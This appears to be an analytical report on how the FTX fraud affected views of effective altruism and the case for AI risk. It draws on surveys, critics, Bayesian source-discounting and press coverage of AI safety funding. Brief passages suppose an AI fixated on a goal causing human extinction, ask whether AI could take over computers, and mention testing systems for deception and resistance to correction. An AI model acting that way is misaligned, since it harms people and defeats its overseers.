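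The evidence that FTX caused negative opinions of effective altruism is better for a handful of people. In the 2024 survey, nine of the 4,890 respondents alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine felt negative about the movement, and they made up more than half of the people in the verified group who did. The scandal was apparently the main thing they knew about effective altruism, or at least the first thing that came to mind. This is what one would expect from the research on first impressions.

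Even on the least favorable assumptions, the effect across the whole population is very small. If FTX caused the entire 1.2-point gap and affected 2 percent of adults, the average American's opinion of effective altruism would have fallen by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

In 2025, Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, and 57 percent responded positively, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent were negative. The description mentioned global poverty, factory farming and "risks to the long term future, such as artificial intelligence". If many people had forgotten about FTX but kept a vague dislike of its founder's causes, we would expect more negative responses. But respondents may have been approving of the charity work and ignoring the mention of AI, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have responded to the argument for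 AI risk.

The share with a positive view had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans, older people and people with less education. FTX is unlikely to explain the decline, because fewer people recognized the company over the same period, and older and less educated people were among the least likely to know what effective altruism was.

Rethink Priorities planned at least three more rounds of Pulse after the first, but it does not appear to have published one for 2026. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* mentions only the second round. The figures may have changed since, because Bankman-Fried has been back in the news. *Sam Bankman-Fried is waging a social media campaign for a pardon* (Schwartz, 2026) described his efforts in February, and stories about the value of FTX's old Anthropic shares followed in the autumn.

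### Students and members

Effective altruists recruit heavily at universities, so their leaders worried about what students would think. Rethink Priorities arranged interviews with students on several campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, when the scandal was recent. Most had never heard of effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what effective altruism meant or where they had first heard of it. That is 5.6 percent, or about 3 to 9 percent allowing for sampling error.

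Some versions of the forum summary give 18 students instead of 13. The author noticed the mistake when a reader asked about the percentage. Eighteen students had mentioned FTX, but five of them had not encountered effective altruism, so they should not have been counted among the 233 who had.

The low figure partly reflects what the interviewers asked. A student who joined a reading group in 2021 and was appalled by the fraud in 2022 would have said they first heard of effective altruism from the reading group. The same reader suggested asking students whether they had any concerns or negative opinions about the movement, which would have been a better test. Still, if many students had come to think of effective altruism as the FTX philosophy, more than one in 18 would surely have mentioned FTX when asked what effective altruism meant.

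In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the organizers of its university groups how worried they were about their reputation on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organizers mentioned FTX, and both said they had not seen any effect.

Effective altruists all knew about both the movement and FTX, so we would expect them to have reacted more strongly than the public, and they did. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022 and found that their satisfaction with the movement had dropped by between half a point and a full point on a ten-point scale, to around 7.5. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower rating afterward and 4 percent gave a higher one. Two-thirds of the drops were one point. More than 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

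The survey covered only members who had stayed and chose to respond, so the figures leave out anyone who had quit in disgust. Part of the respondents' anger was about things outsiders didn't know about, such as how leaders had behaved and how little they said afterward. This anger doesn't imply that members came to doubt the case for AI risk.

### Who is missing from the surveys

The public's opinion may matter less to AI safety than the opinions of a few thousand people. Machine learning researchers decide whether to work on the problem, donors whether to fund it, officials whether to regulate, and journalists how to describe it to everyone else. A survey of the general public includes too few people from these groups to measure what they think. Even if the United States had 100,000 machine learning researchers, a random sample of 5,600 adults would include about two.

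The effect is probably larger in these groups. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what effective altruism was, and awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and people who had attended elite universities. At some of those universities, awareness may exceed 10 percent. Many people in the technology industry and in Washington fit that profile. They are also more likely to have followed the FTX story closely, and some had met the people involved.

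Climategate shows how far a professional audience can differ from the public in its exposure to a scandal. In early 2010, researchers at George Mason University surveyed television weather forecasters, who are often the only scientifically trained people their millions of viewers regularly hear from. According to *'Climategate' undermined belief in global warming among many TV meteorologists, study shows* (2011), 82 percent of respondents had heard of the affair, and it weakened many forecasters' belief in global warming, at least for a time. If FTX had a similar effect on AI reporters or congressional staff, it could have influenced far more people than had ever heard of effective altruism.

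The evidence about these groups is mostly hearsay. The forum summary reports secondhand that people who worked in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX and describes this as plausible, although a colleague of its author suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much anyone else cares about the movement's dramas. Fundraisers for organizations linked to the Centre for Effective Altruism said that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few others had given more to make up for the lost FTX money, and most had changed little.

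The author guessed that donations to specific causes had barely fallen, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, and that donations for building the movement had fallen mildly to moderately. If so, donors made the distinction that the experiments on shared labels would predict, and an AI safety group that did not present itself as part of effective altruism was fairly safe from losing donations.

One reader of the summary suspected that machine learning researchers, Bay Area technology workers and academics at leading universities might think much worse of effective altruism than its members or the general public did, and asked whether anyone planned to survey them. The author knew of no plans, but thought the results would help AI safety projects decide how to present themselves to AI researchers.

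## Does the fraud give anyone a reason to doubt the case for AI risk?

The fraud is a modest reason to trust some of the people who warn about AI less, and a stronger reason to worry about how donors funded their work. It is almost no reason to think that AI is safe. Fraud at a crypto exchange doesn't change how a future AI system will behave, so it matters only to people whose beliefs about AI risk rest on trust in those involved. That probably includes most readers, since few have the time or training to check the technical argument themselves.

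### Missing the fraud next door

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument within three days of the bankruptcy, in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022). He wrote that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund "saw the existential risk to…Future Fund", although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He was therefore skeptical that they could predict existential risks in far more complex and distant systems. He preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning such predictions.

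The argument that people who missed an existential risk to their own fund can't be trusted to predict existential risks to humanity is partly a play on words. An existential risk to a fund is the risk that it will close, which has little to do with human extinction, and a volcanologist whose bank fails is still an authority on volcanoes. But volcanologists can be judged by whether they predicted past eruptions. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because there has never been one, so outsiders have to judge the forecasters partly by their general good sense, and how they handled FTX is evidence about that. One commenter on Daily Nous thought this evidence was decisive, arguing that a moral theory that judges actions by their consequences is useless to people who can't foresee what will happen within days.

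The evidence is weaker if many sensible people made the same mistake of trusting FTX, and a great many did. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast interview, MacAskill said that leading investment firms had backed FTX. The financial writer Michael Lewis had followed Bankman-Fried around with almost unlimited access and noticed nothing wrong. A commenter on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) described a friend outside the movement who traded crypto. In August 2022 the friend had called Bankman-Fried "a bit evil" and complained that there was barely any divide between the exchange and Alameda, which was close to the central problem. The friend kept his savings on FTX anyway and lost most of them.

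The fund's advisers had warnings that most investors lacked. Several people had quit Alameda in its early days after a dispute with Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill, who was in touch with them, heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless. When FTX became a huge success, MacAskill and even some of those who had left concluded that the complaints had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. They treated his success as evidence of good character, which was a failure of judgment.

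Judging a technology differs from judging a donor's honesty. Bankman-Fried hid the evidence and lied about it, and a proper audit would probably have exposed him. The advocates' argument about AI is public, and the Future Fund had offered large prizes to anyone who could refute it. Wishful thinking would also have inclined the fund's staff to trust their donor, whereas it would incline most people to believe that AI is safe. However, a researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous has a motive to keep believing that it is.

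One forecasting tournament partly tests whether skill at one kind of prediction carries over to another. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. Thirty-eight have since been settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and all the correlations between accuracy on those questions and concern about existential risk were close to zero. If success at predicting AI test scores and hydrogen prices doesn't help identify whose long-term fears are credible, failure to spot a fraud presumably helps even less.

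This was a weak test, because the groups of forecasters differed little in accuracy and individuals did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. It doesn't vindicate the people who fear AI either. But the tournament gives a reason not to be reassured by doubts about forecasters. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters saw a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Someone persuaded by Cowen should be less confident in Beckstead's implied 6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, but the true risk could be higher as well as lower.

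The risk would also deserve attention if it were much lower. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. If Beckstead had overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the real chance would be 0.06 percent, which is still 6,000 times Price's limit.

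A swindler could exploit this rule by inventing an enormous disaster and demanding money to prevent it. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that we should rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. That is reasonable, but it means their credibility matters after all. A reader who knew of the danger only from people around Bankman-Fried would have needed another source.

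In *Against learning from dramatic events*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who belongs to the effective altruism movement, argues that a single event should have little effect on the views of people who had already allowed for it. For example, he says, someone who puts the chance of a lab-leak pandemic at about 20 percent per decade should raise that estimate only to 27.5 percent if it turned out that COVID-19 had started that way. Similarly, anyone who expected a movement of thousands to include some dishonest people shouldn't be shocked to find one. But Alexander makes an exception for events that reveal a deeper flaw in one's view of the world, and some critics thought FTX had revealed such a flaw in the movement's ethics.

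### Could the stakes excuse a fraud?

If preventing extinction could save 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the savings of a million customers count for almost nothing in comparison. The philosopher Alice Crary, a longtime critic of effective altruism, argues that on longtermist reasoning even a tiny improvement in humanity's odds "would justify almost any means". In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) acknowledges that many longtermists oppose violent or extreme measures, but thinks their theory gives them few safeguards. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, recalled Bankman-Fried saying in an interview that he would gamble the whole world if the expected value was even slightly positive.

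MacAskill answered this charge almost at once. He wrote that if the people at FTX had committed fraud, they had abandoned the movement's principles, and that a "clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose “ends justify the means” reasoning". He cited earlier warnings against such reasoning, including passages from his own book. He also admitted that he had considered the risk of people misusing the movement's ideas to cause harm speculative and unlikely, and that he had probably been wrong.

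Some people found the reply odd, according to the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*. Effective altruism owes much to utilitarianism, which holds that only results can justify an action. MacAskill gave a fuller defense in 2024. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have argued that people should keep strict moral rules because they are bad at calculating when to break them. Stealing from a million customers did enormous harm, so it was a terrible choice even by utilitarian standards.

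This is a good argument against fraud, but it evidently didn't restrain Bankman-Fried. Years earlier, when someone shared an essay on Facebook making the same case, he commented that it was obvious. Eric Schliesser, a philosopher in Amsterdam quoted in Daily Nous, objected that when utilitarian projects go wrong, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners or false beliefs, and never utilitarian thinking itself. He thought they had not worked out how to include the risks of their own doctrine among the consequences they weigh. By their own standards they should, because if teaching people to weigh all consequences leads a few of them to commit fraud, that is a harmful consequence of the teaching, even if those few misunderstood it.

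It is unclear whether Bankman-Fried committed the fraud for philosophical reasons. MacAskill had worried that the trial would uncover a spreadsheet weighing the pros and cons of fraud, but came to doubt that Bankman-Fried had made any such calculation. He cited research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that executives who commit financial crimes seldom plan them carefully and often don't see what they are doing as fraud. MacAskill still worried about indirect effects, such as believing that one's good deeds excuse a bad one. He has an obvious interest in clearing his philosophy of blame, but his explanation is plausible, since many people commit fraud without holding any theory about future generations.

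Even if longtermism caused the fraud, that would be a reason to reject longtermism, or at least to teach it more carefully, rather than to doubt the case for AI risk. The claim that AI might cause human extinction is a prediction, and someone who believes that lying and stealing are always wrong can accept it. In the podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for reducing such risks without relying on longtermist ethics. American government agencies put a price of up to $4 million on saving one life. At that price, the lives of about 330 million Americans are worth some $1,300 trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth about $1.3 billion, more than 40 times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety, though this does not show that the grants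 lowered the risk by that much.

The ethical objection is relevant to whether to believe the advocates. Someone who thinks that high stakes excuse deception might exaggerate the danger to raise money or win political support. A listener who suspects this should give the warning less weight and look for confirmation from people with different moral views. The Future Fund had publicly acknowledged that its whole concern with AI might be a mistake, which is some evidence that it was not deliberately exaggerating.

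### Whose priorities?

Other critics focused more on the donors' power than on their beliefs. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, argue that effective altruists aimed to discourage wasteful giving but did nothing to limit the control of rich donors, who could withdraw their money whenever they disliked how a charity used it. Longtermism then let billionaires present their pet projects as a rigorous concern for humanity. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to the study of risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, although malaria had killed 627,000 people the year before.

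That comparison is between a whole field and a single charity, and the movement overall was giving much more to global health than to AI. Táíwò and Stein also argue that a fraudulent crypto company, or a billionaire with ulterior motives, is far more likely than a "robot apocalypse". They are surely right about the odds, but that doesn't mean the less likely event can be ignored. People install smoke alarms even though house fires are less common than burglaries.

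In a *Wired* essay published a month after the collapse, Timnit Gebru applied a similar criticism to AI research. She argued that wealthy people who feared superintelligence had helped to finance the companies racing to build it, while present harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers got less attention. Luke Kemp of Cambridge had already objected, in a 2021 paper with Carla Zoe Cremer, that people with a narrow, techno-utopian outlook dominated the study of existential risk. Kemp studies existential risk himself, and he wanted a wider range of people to decide which dangers matter and what to do about them. One can therefore accept much of this criticism and still believe that humanity is in danger.

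The FTX affair supports the complaint about governance. Crary notes that the Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organization, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. These ties show that a small group of people was involved in both giving and receiving the money, though they don't show that MacAskill did anything improper. Táíwò and Stein mention one remedy proposed by former effective altruists, which is to give the people affected by a charity's work democratic control over it.

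If all these critics are right, donors should spend their money differently or give up some control over it. Whether AI could cause extinction is a separate question, because a badly run charity can be working on a real problem. Still, donors' influence affects how much weight the number of worried researchers deserves. If donors mostly hire people who already fear AI, 100 worried researchers are weaker evidence than 100 who reached the same conclusion before anyone offered them a job. AI companies have far more money than charities, and they have a motive to hire people who think the technology is manageable. A simple count of experts on either side is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

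MacAskill drew a lesson from the scandal that his critics might accept. He said on Clearer Thinking that some people concerned about AI had concentrated on putting "good guys" in charge of developing it, and that he now thought oversight and incentives mattered more. At FTX, people who claimed to be working for humanity had controlled billions of dollars with hardly any supervision, and the fraud showed how badly people in that position can behave. The Future Fund had feared that AI might give a small group that kind of power, so the fraud made that part of its argument more convincing.

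### A philosophy that suits the rich

Crary thinks suspicions of fraud are "a sideshow" and that longtermism would be corrupt even if its donors obeyed every law. In her view, it has succeeded because it is compatible with the economic system that made its donors rich, not because its moral reasoning is good. It lets donors see themselves as saviors of the world without having to ask whether their wealth comes from a system that does harm.

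Crary's main example is climate change. She objects that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, in their books on the long-term future, considered new technology and international agreements but not the deeper social change she believes is necessary. Both ranked AI above climate change because they thought it was more likely to cause extinction. Crary suspects they also did so because they could imagine tackling AI with the kinds of tools they already had. She also rejects the idea that a disaster matters much less if some people survive it, since climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and it does the most harm to people who have long suffered injustice.

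Explaining why people believe something doesn't show whether it is true. Dentists have a financial interest in tooth decay, but tooth decay is still real. However, if billionaires would have funded this work whether or not AI was dangerous, their support is no evidence of danger, and people who were persuaded by the amount of money behind AI safety have lost that reason to believe in the risk.

It's also doubtful that fear of AI suits the rich as well as Crary thinks longtermism does. *Nature*'s editors, whom Price criticizes, claimed in 2023 that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. But the pause that the March 2023 open letter demanded would have been costly for anyone who had invested in the most powerful systems.

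Crary's best arguments are about what people ought to care about, and she doesn't analyze how advanced AI systems would behave. Her case doesn't depend on the scandal either. She had already published her main criticisms of effective altruism in 2021, and if the fraud is a side issue, it can't add much to them.

### How much should a reader discount a source?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to say more exactly what a discredited source should do to someone's beliefs. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply it to arguments from sources of varying reliability. A listener should ask how likely the source would be to make a claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a factor that measures what the testimony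 is worth:

new odds = old odds × P(testimony if the danger is real) / P(testimony if it is not)

In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader then hears a warning from an apparently trustworthy expert and decides that it should triple the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Later the reader learns that the expert was close to Bankman-Fried and decides that the warning should have multiplied the original odds by only 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent.

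| What the reader now thinks of the expert | Factor | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| As trustworthy as before | 3 | 25% |
| Half as informative | 1.5 | 14% |
| Would give the same warning whether or not it was true | 1 | 10% |
| More likely to give the warning if it was false | 0.5 | 5% |

The reader's estimate has fallen by 11 points but is still above the original 10 percent. Discrediting a source only removes the support that the source gave, though the drop could easily feel like evidence that AI is safe. Even if the reader decides that the expert's word is worth nothing, the estimate only returns to 10 percent.

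The last row of the table describes an exception, a source who is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a known liar, whose claims make us believe the opposite. A fraud at a crypto exchange gives readers no reason to treat effective altruists this way, because it doesn't suggest that they warn about AI more when it is safe.

Weak support can also backfire. A job reference that praises James only for being punctual and polite makes an employer wonder why it doesn't mention his work. In a paper on being "damned by faint praise", Hahn and co-authors show how this reaction can be rational if the listener expects a source to mention any better evidence. A reader who assumed that such a rich fund had assembled the best possible case for AI risk, and then found the case feeble, could reasonably become more skeptical because of the poor argument,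 though not because of the fraud.

The exception most likely to apply in practice is a reader whose original 10 percent came from articles and conversations that repeated what the same experts had said. That reader would have reason to discount part of the original estimate too, and could properly end up below 10 percent. This doesn't apply to someone who reached 10 percent by studying the technical arguments.

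All this describes what a reader should do, but people may find it hard to do. Courts sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence of a witness's bad character, an instruction newspaper readers don't get. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) study whether jurors can follow it, starting from the intuition that the evidence will affect their beliefs anyway.

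### Testimony from outside the FTX circle

Readers no longer need to rely on anyone who was close to Bankman-Fried. According to Price, by 2023 the people worried about existential risk from AI included many of the field's leading scientists, in universities as well as companies. One was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who gave the BBC's prestigious Reith Lectures in 2021. Price acknowledges that some major figures disagree, but he thinks the burden of proof falls more heavily on them, since wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

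It isn't always easy to say who was independent of Bankman-Fried and his backers. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. Tallinn had also provided a good part of an early $50 million loan to Alameda, according to a profile of Bankman-Fried by the investment firm Sequoia, quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous. This connection doesn't cast doubt on Price's reasoning, which anyone can check, but a reader who wanted sources with no ties to Bankman-Fried's backers would have to leave out some well-known people.

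Many of the worried scientists had read the same books and talked to one another, so 100 signatures on a letter are weaker evidence than 100 independent investigations. But the scientists were able to judge the argument, whereas effective altruists had mostly asked the public to accept their assessment of a technology that other people were building. Once specialists in that technology have examined the same argument and found it serious, discounting the effective altruists' endorsement loses little. Similarly, a patient who learns that a doctor has been convicted of fraud should get a second opinion, but if a better-qualified doctor looks at the same scans and agrees with the diagnosis, the first doctor's honesty hardly matters.

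Some of the newer evidence doesn't depend on anyone's character. The mathematical results that surprised the tournament's forecasters would be just as impressive whoever had predicted them. They support the part of the argument about how quickly AI is becoming more capable, although a system can be very good at mathematics and still be safe. Researchers can also test whether existing systems deceive people or resist correction, and others can repeat the tests. No one can yet run such tests on a superintelligence, so the public still has to rely on expert judgment about how one would behave. The experts disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with FTX.

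## How did FTX figure in later reporting on AI safety organizations?

In the year after the first explainers, reporters often named Bankman-Fried in stories about the people and money behind AI safety, even when he had played no part in the events. They usually mentioned him briefly to explain what effective altruism was. Most of these stories were about donors, political influence or the movement's culture.

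The evidence comes mainly from ten articles published between March 2023 and January 2024. The sample is hand-picked and probably overrepresents Bankman-Fried, because anyone who looks for articles about effective altruism and AI will find him mentioned more often than someone who reads all AI news.

### "A movement made famous by"

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In the sixth paragraph, the reporter explained that the foundation was close to effective altruism, "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

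Reporters have perhaps a dozen words to introduce something unfamiliar before readers lose track of the story, so they use such phrases to relate it to something readers already know, much as they might describe a small town as 40 miles from Chicago. Far more Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried than could explain effective altruism, and his trial was in the news that month.

Mentioning Bankman-Fried to explain what effective altruism was could make the movement look dishonest. Someone who had never heard of it would have learned its name and its connection with a disgraced businessman in the same sentence, and might have remembered little else about it. Experiments by Chou and colleagues suggest that a shared label can be enough to spread distrust from one organization to another, and Politico's readers learned that Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried were both associated with effective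 altruism.

"Made famous" was an exaggeration, at least for the general public. Surveys found that hardly any more Americans understood effective altruism that month than before FTX collapsed. Politico's readers, many of whom work in politics, were probably better informed.

The word "disgraced" also appeared before a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried. It fairly described his reputation, since his company had failed and billions of dollars of customers' money were missing, but readers got the stigma without learning what he was accused of. Roose's (2023) New York Times profile of Anthropic that July, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, instead described him as awaiting trial on fraud charges.

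One way to judge a mention's relevance is by what readers would lose without it. If Roose had left out Bankman-Fried, his readers would not have learned who had put more than $500 million into the company he was profiling. Politico's readers would have lost a convenient way to recognize effective altruism, but no information about who was paying the fellows.

### Students, donors and Anthropic

Some editors used the scandal to attract readers to a different story. On 13 March 2023, Bloomberg Businessweek published a long article by Huet (2023), *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*. The summary under the headline described effective altruism as having become "a punchline" after Bankman-Fried's fall, then previewed an account of a wider network of beliefs, funding and alleged abuse in the tech industry. The article itself opened with a woman who, at 14, had loved a piece of Harry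 Potter fan fiction popular among rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism. It appeared nine days before the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the editors may have thought more readers would recognize the crypto scandal than the fear of AI.

A July 2023 Washington Post feature on student AI safety clubs, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News (2023), listed Sam Bankman-Fried, the "disgraced FTX founder", among donors who had helped move fears about AI from the margins of the industry into the mainstream. The others were Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried belonged on the list because the FTX Future Fund had paid for students' summer projects and promised money for a course in machine learning and safety. Mentioning these grants would have made his connection with campuses clearer.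 Most of the money in the article, however, came from Open Philanthropy, which had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent for the field.

Later in the feature, the Post described effective altruism as one of the AI safety movement's "reputational hazards" and mentioned two scandals, the fall of Bankman-Fried and an old racist message by Nick Bostrom. But the field had an image problem before either scandal became public. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI safety group, had used the same phrase in a plan he published in the summer of 2022, when Bankman-Fried was still admired. He planned to recruit students and avoid approaching professors who did not share the group's concerns. That September he advertised a seminar on AI safety without mentioning effective altruism or longtermism.

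The group stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence* because of a scandal involving Bostrom. The Post reported no similar reaction to FTX, though one university club is weak evidence about the field.

The Post also explained the danger better than most of the 2022 explainers had. It described an AI, not necessarily conscious, that becomes fixated on a goal as mundane as making paper clips and causes human extinction in pursuing it. It also quoted a skeptic, Paul Edwards, who helped to teach a Stanford class on human extinction. He thought an AI could not take over all the necessary computers because, for at least 20 or 30 years, too many people would be involved in running them. A reader new to the idea would have learned that a disgraced man had funded it, but would also have read an argument for it and an objection to it.

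Roose had the strongest reason to mention Bankman-Fried and wrote about him at greater length. He called him "the most famous E.A. of all". The surveys support this, since hardly anyone recognized the movement's philosophers. Roose reported that the shares were apparently tied up in FTX's bankruptcy. He also wrote that the movement's reputation had suffered and that Anthropic had distanced itself from effective altruism, although many of the company's early employees were effective altruists and much of its early funding came from rich people connected with the movement. Rival companies were more eager to gossip with Roose about this connection than about anything else, so reporters may have heard about it partly because competitors wanted them to.

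In the profile's toughest criticisms, which were unrelated to fraud, skeptics suspected AI companies of spreading fear to advertise how powerful their products were. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that a developer who really believed language models could end humanity should stop building more advanced ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company could study the most advanced models only by building them, and that discoveries that made AI more dangerous often helped make it safer. He also argued that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found this last argument the least convincing, but his profile was largely sympathetic, even though it named Bankman-Fried. He came away reassured by how worried the staff were, and wrote that the tech industry might need more of their anxiety.

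### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington

Politico's investigation was much more hostile, mostly because of conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. The fellows worked for senators who were preparing AI laws, while Open Philanthropy and its backers had close ties to companies those laws would affect. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's staff sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the fellows would help pass licensing rules that only a few large companies could satisfy.

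Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that the rules would cost the large companies most. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term dangers from AI. Politico had found an August 2022 document that said the program would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Readers did not need to know about FTX to assess these claims.

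The reporter described Bankman-Fried only as the man who had made effective altruism famous. Mentioning his political donations would have helped readers judge the risk, because he was a recent example of a billionaire from the same movement buying influence in Washington. He had been a major donor, partly with customers' money.

Politico also missed a more relevant connection between FTX and the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the May 2023 statement on extinction. Politico reported that the center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. FTX had given it even more, but this became public only 12 days after the article, through FTX's bankruptcy case. After that, reporters covering the center's funding had good reason to name FTX.

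Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) summarized the investigation without starting from the FTX scandal. The summary appeared in Eye on AI, the Fortune newsletter in which Kahn had written about FTX and AI the previous November. Lazzaro introduced Open Philanthropy as an organization with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. This description was more useful than a reference to Bankman-Fried because it showed where the conflict of interest might lie.

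Some readers noticed the connection. Naked Capitalism, a blog about finance and politics, quoted Politico's identifying phrase in full in its post *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*. In a footnote, the blogger found it creepy that effective altruism still seemed well regarded in Washington and Silicon Valley, although Bankman-Fried's role "should have tarnished it permanently". At least five of the 30 comments mentioned him or FTX. One commenter saw the fellowships as proof that "the SBF model" of influencing regulators was still in use.

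The blog's readers already distrusted financiers, and the post's main argument was economic and did not depend on Bankman-Fried. The blogger thought AI companies were spreading panic because their technology was easy to copy and regulation would keep small competitors out.

The post contains two small pieces of evidence about first exposure. The blogger had seen little public discussion of AI destroying humanity apart from short remarks by people like Elon Musk, although hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the extinction statement five months earlier. And one commenter, who described effective altruism as a kind of cult, had begun reading about it because of the FTX scandal and explained to the others how the movement was connected with AI. The scandal had led that person to the subject of AI risk, or at least to the movement behind it.

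Politico returned to the subject at the end of 2023 in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the lives and manners of effective altruists in Washington. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said that members of the movement tended to go by three letters, "like SBF", and the reporter then explained who Bankman-Fried was and what he had stolen. The mention was incidental, since using initials has no bearing on whether someone is honest, or on whether AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, which was one of the policy disputes in the article.

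In the same Politico article, Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, said he now called his field "systems safety" because AI safety was "a tainted word". Politico attributed this to effective altruists taking over the discussion, which Dobbe had watched since he was a student at Berkeley a decade earlier.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, 15 days after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had agreed to return and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. The dispute had nothing to do with FTX but was connected to effective altruism, because two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,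 had ties to the movement.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's first-day story, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman, the face of the AI boom* (2023), did not mention effective altruism, FTX or Bankman-Fried. It named all four directors and identified Toner by her job at Georgetown University. It also reported Altman's warnings about the existential dangers of AI, and some computer scientists' complaint that such warnings distracted from present harms.

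OpenAI's board gave so little explanation for firing Sam Altman that others offered their own. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one theory was that Altman had hidden a technical breakthrough, and another was that the directors had fallen out, with Helen Toner and her links to effective altruism at the center of the dispute. Once effective altruism was part of the story, writers had to explain it to readers, many of whom had last heard of it, if at all, in connection with Bankman-Fried.

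Three days after the firing, a Fortune newsletter on cryptocurrency carried an article by Roberts (2023), *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. Roberts began by noting that a founder named Sam had been at the center of a disaster two Novembers in a row. He conceded that the parallel was only a joke and that nobody yet knew how much effective altruism had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI. Even so, the headline grouped the two affairs together. His subscribers had been reading about FTX for a year, so the comparison was a natural one.

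The technology newsletter Platformer was kinder to effective altruism. Its *OpenAI's alignment problem* recalled that the movement's reputation "cratered" along with the fortunes of "one of its most famous adherents", then explained that ordinary members mainly wanted to think harder about how to do good. A blogger who reposted a New York Times story by Metz (2023) added a note for readers who did not know the community around LessWrong, saying that Bankman-Fried had been an advocate.

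In a January 2024 newsletter, Fortune described FTX and OpenAI as two of effective altruism's "corporate champions" and argued that their troubles revealed a flaw in how the movement thought about business. The description fits OpenAI poorly, since most of its leaders were not effective altruists and it was making money from a popular product.

The two failures were also nearly opposite. Hardly anyone at FTX had the power to restrain the founder, whereas OpenAI's board had that power and used it against a chief executive it believed was dishonest, until employees and investors forced it to back down. One might blame effective altruists for two different mistakes: trusting a founder too much at FTX and handling a dismissal badly at OpenAI. A reader who knew only that both companies had a link to the movement would have missed this difference.

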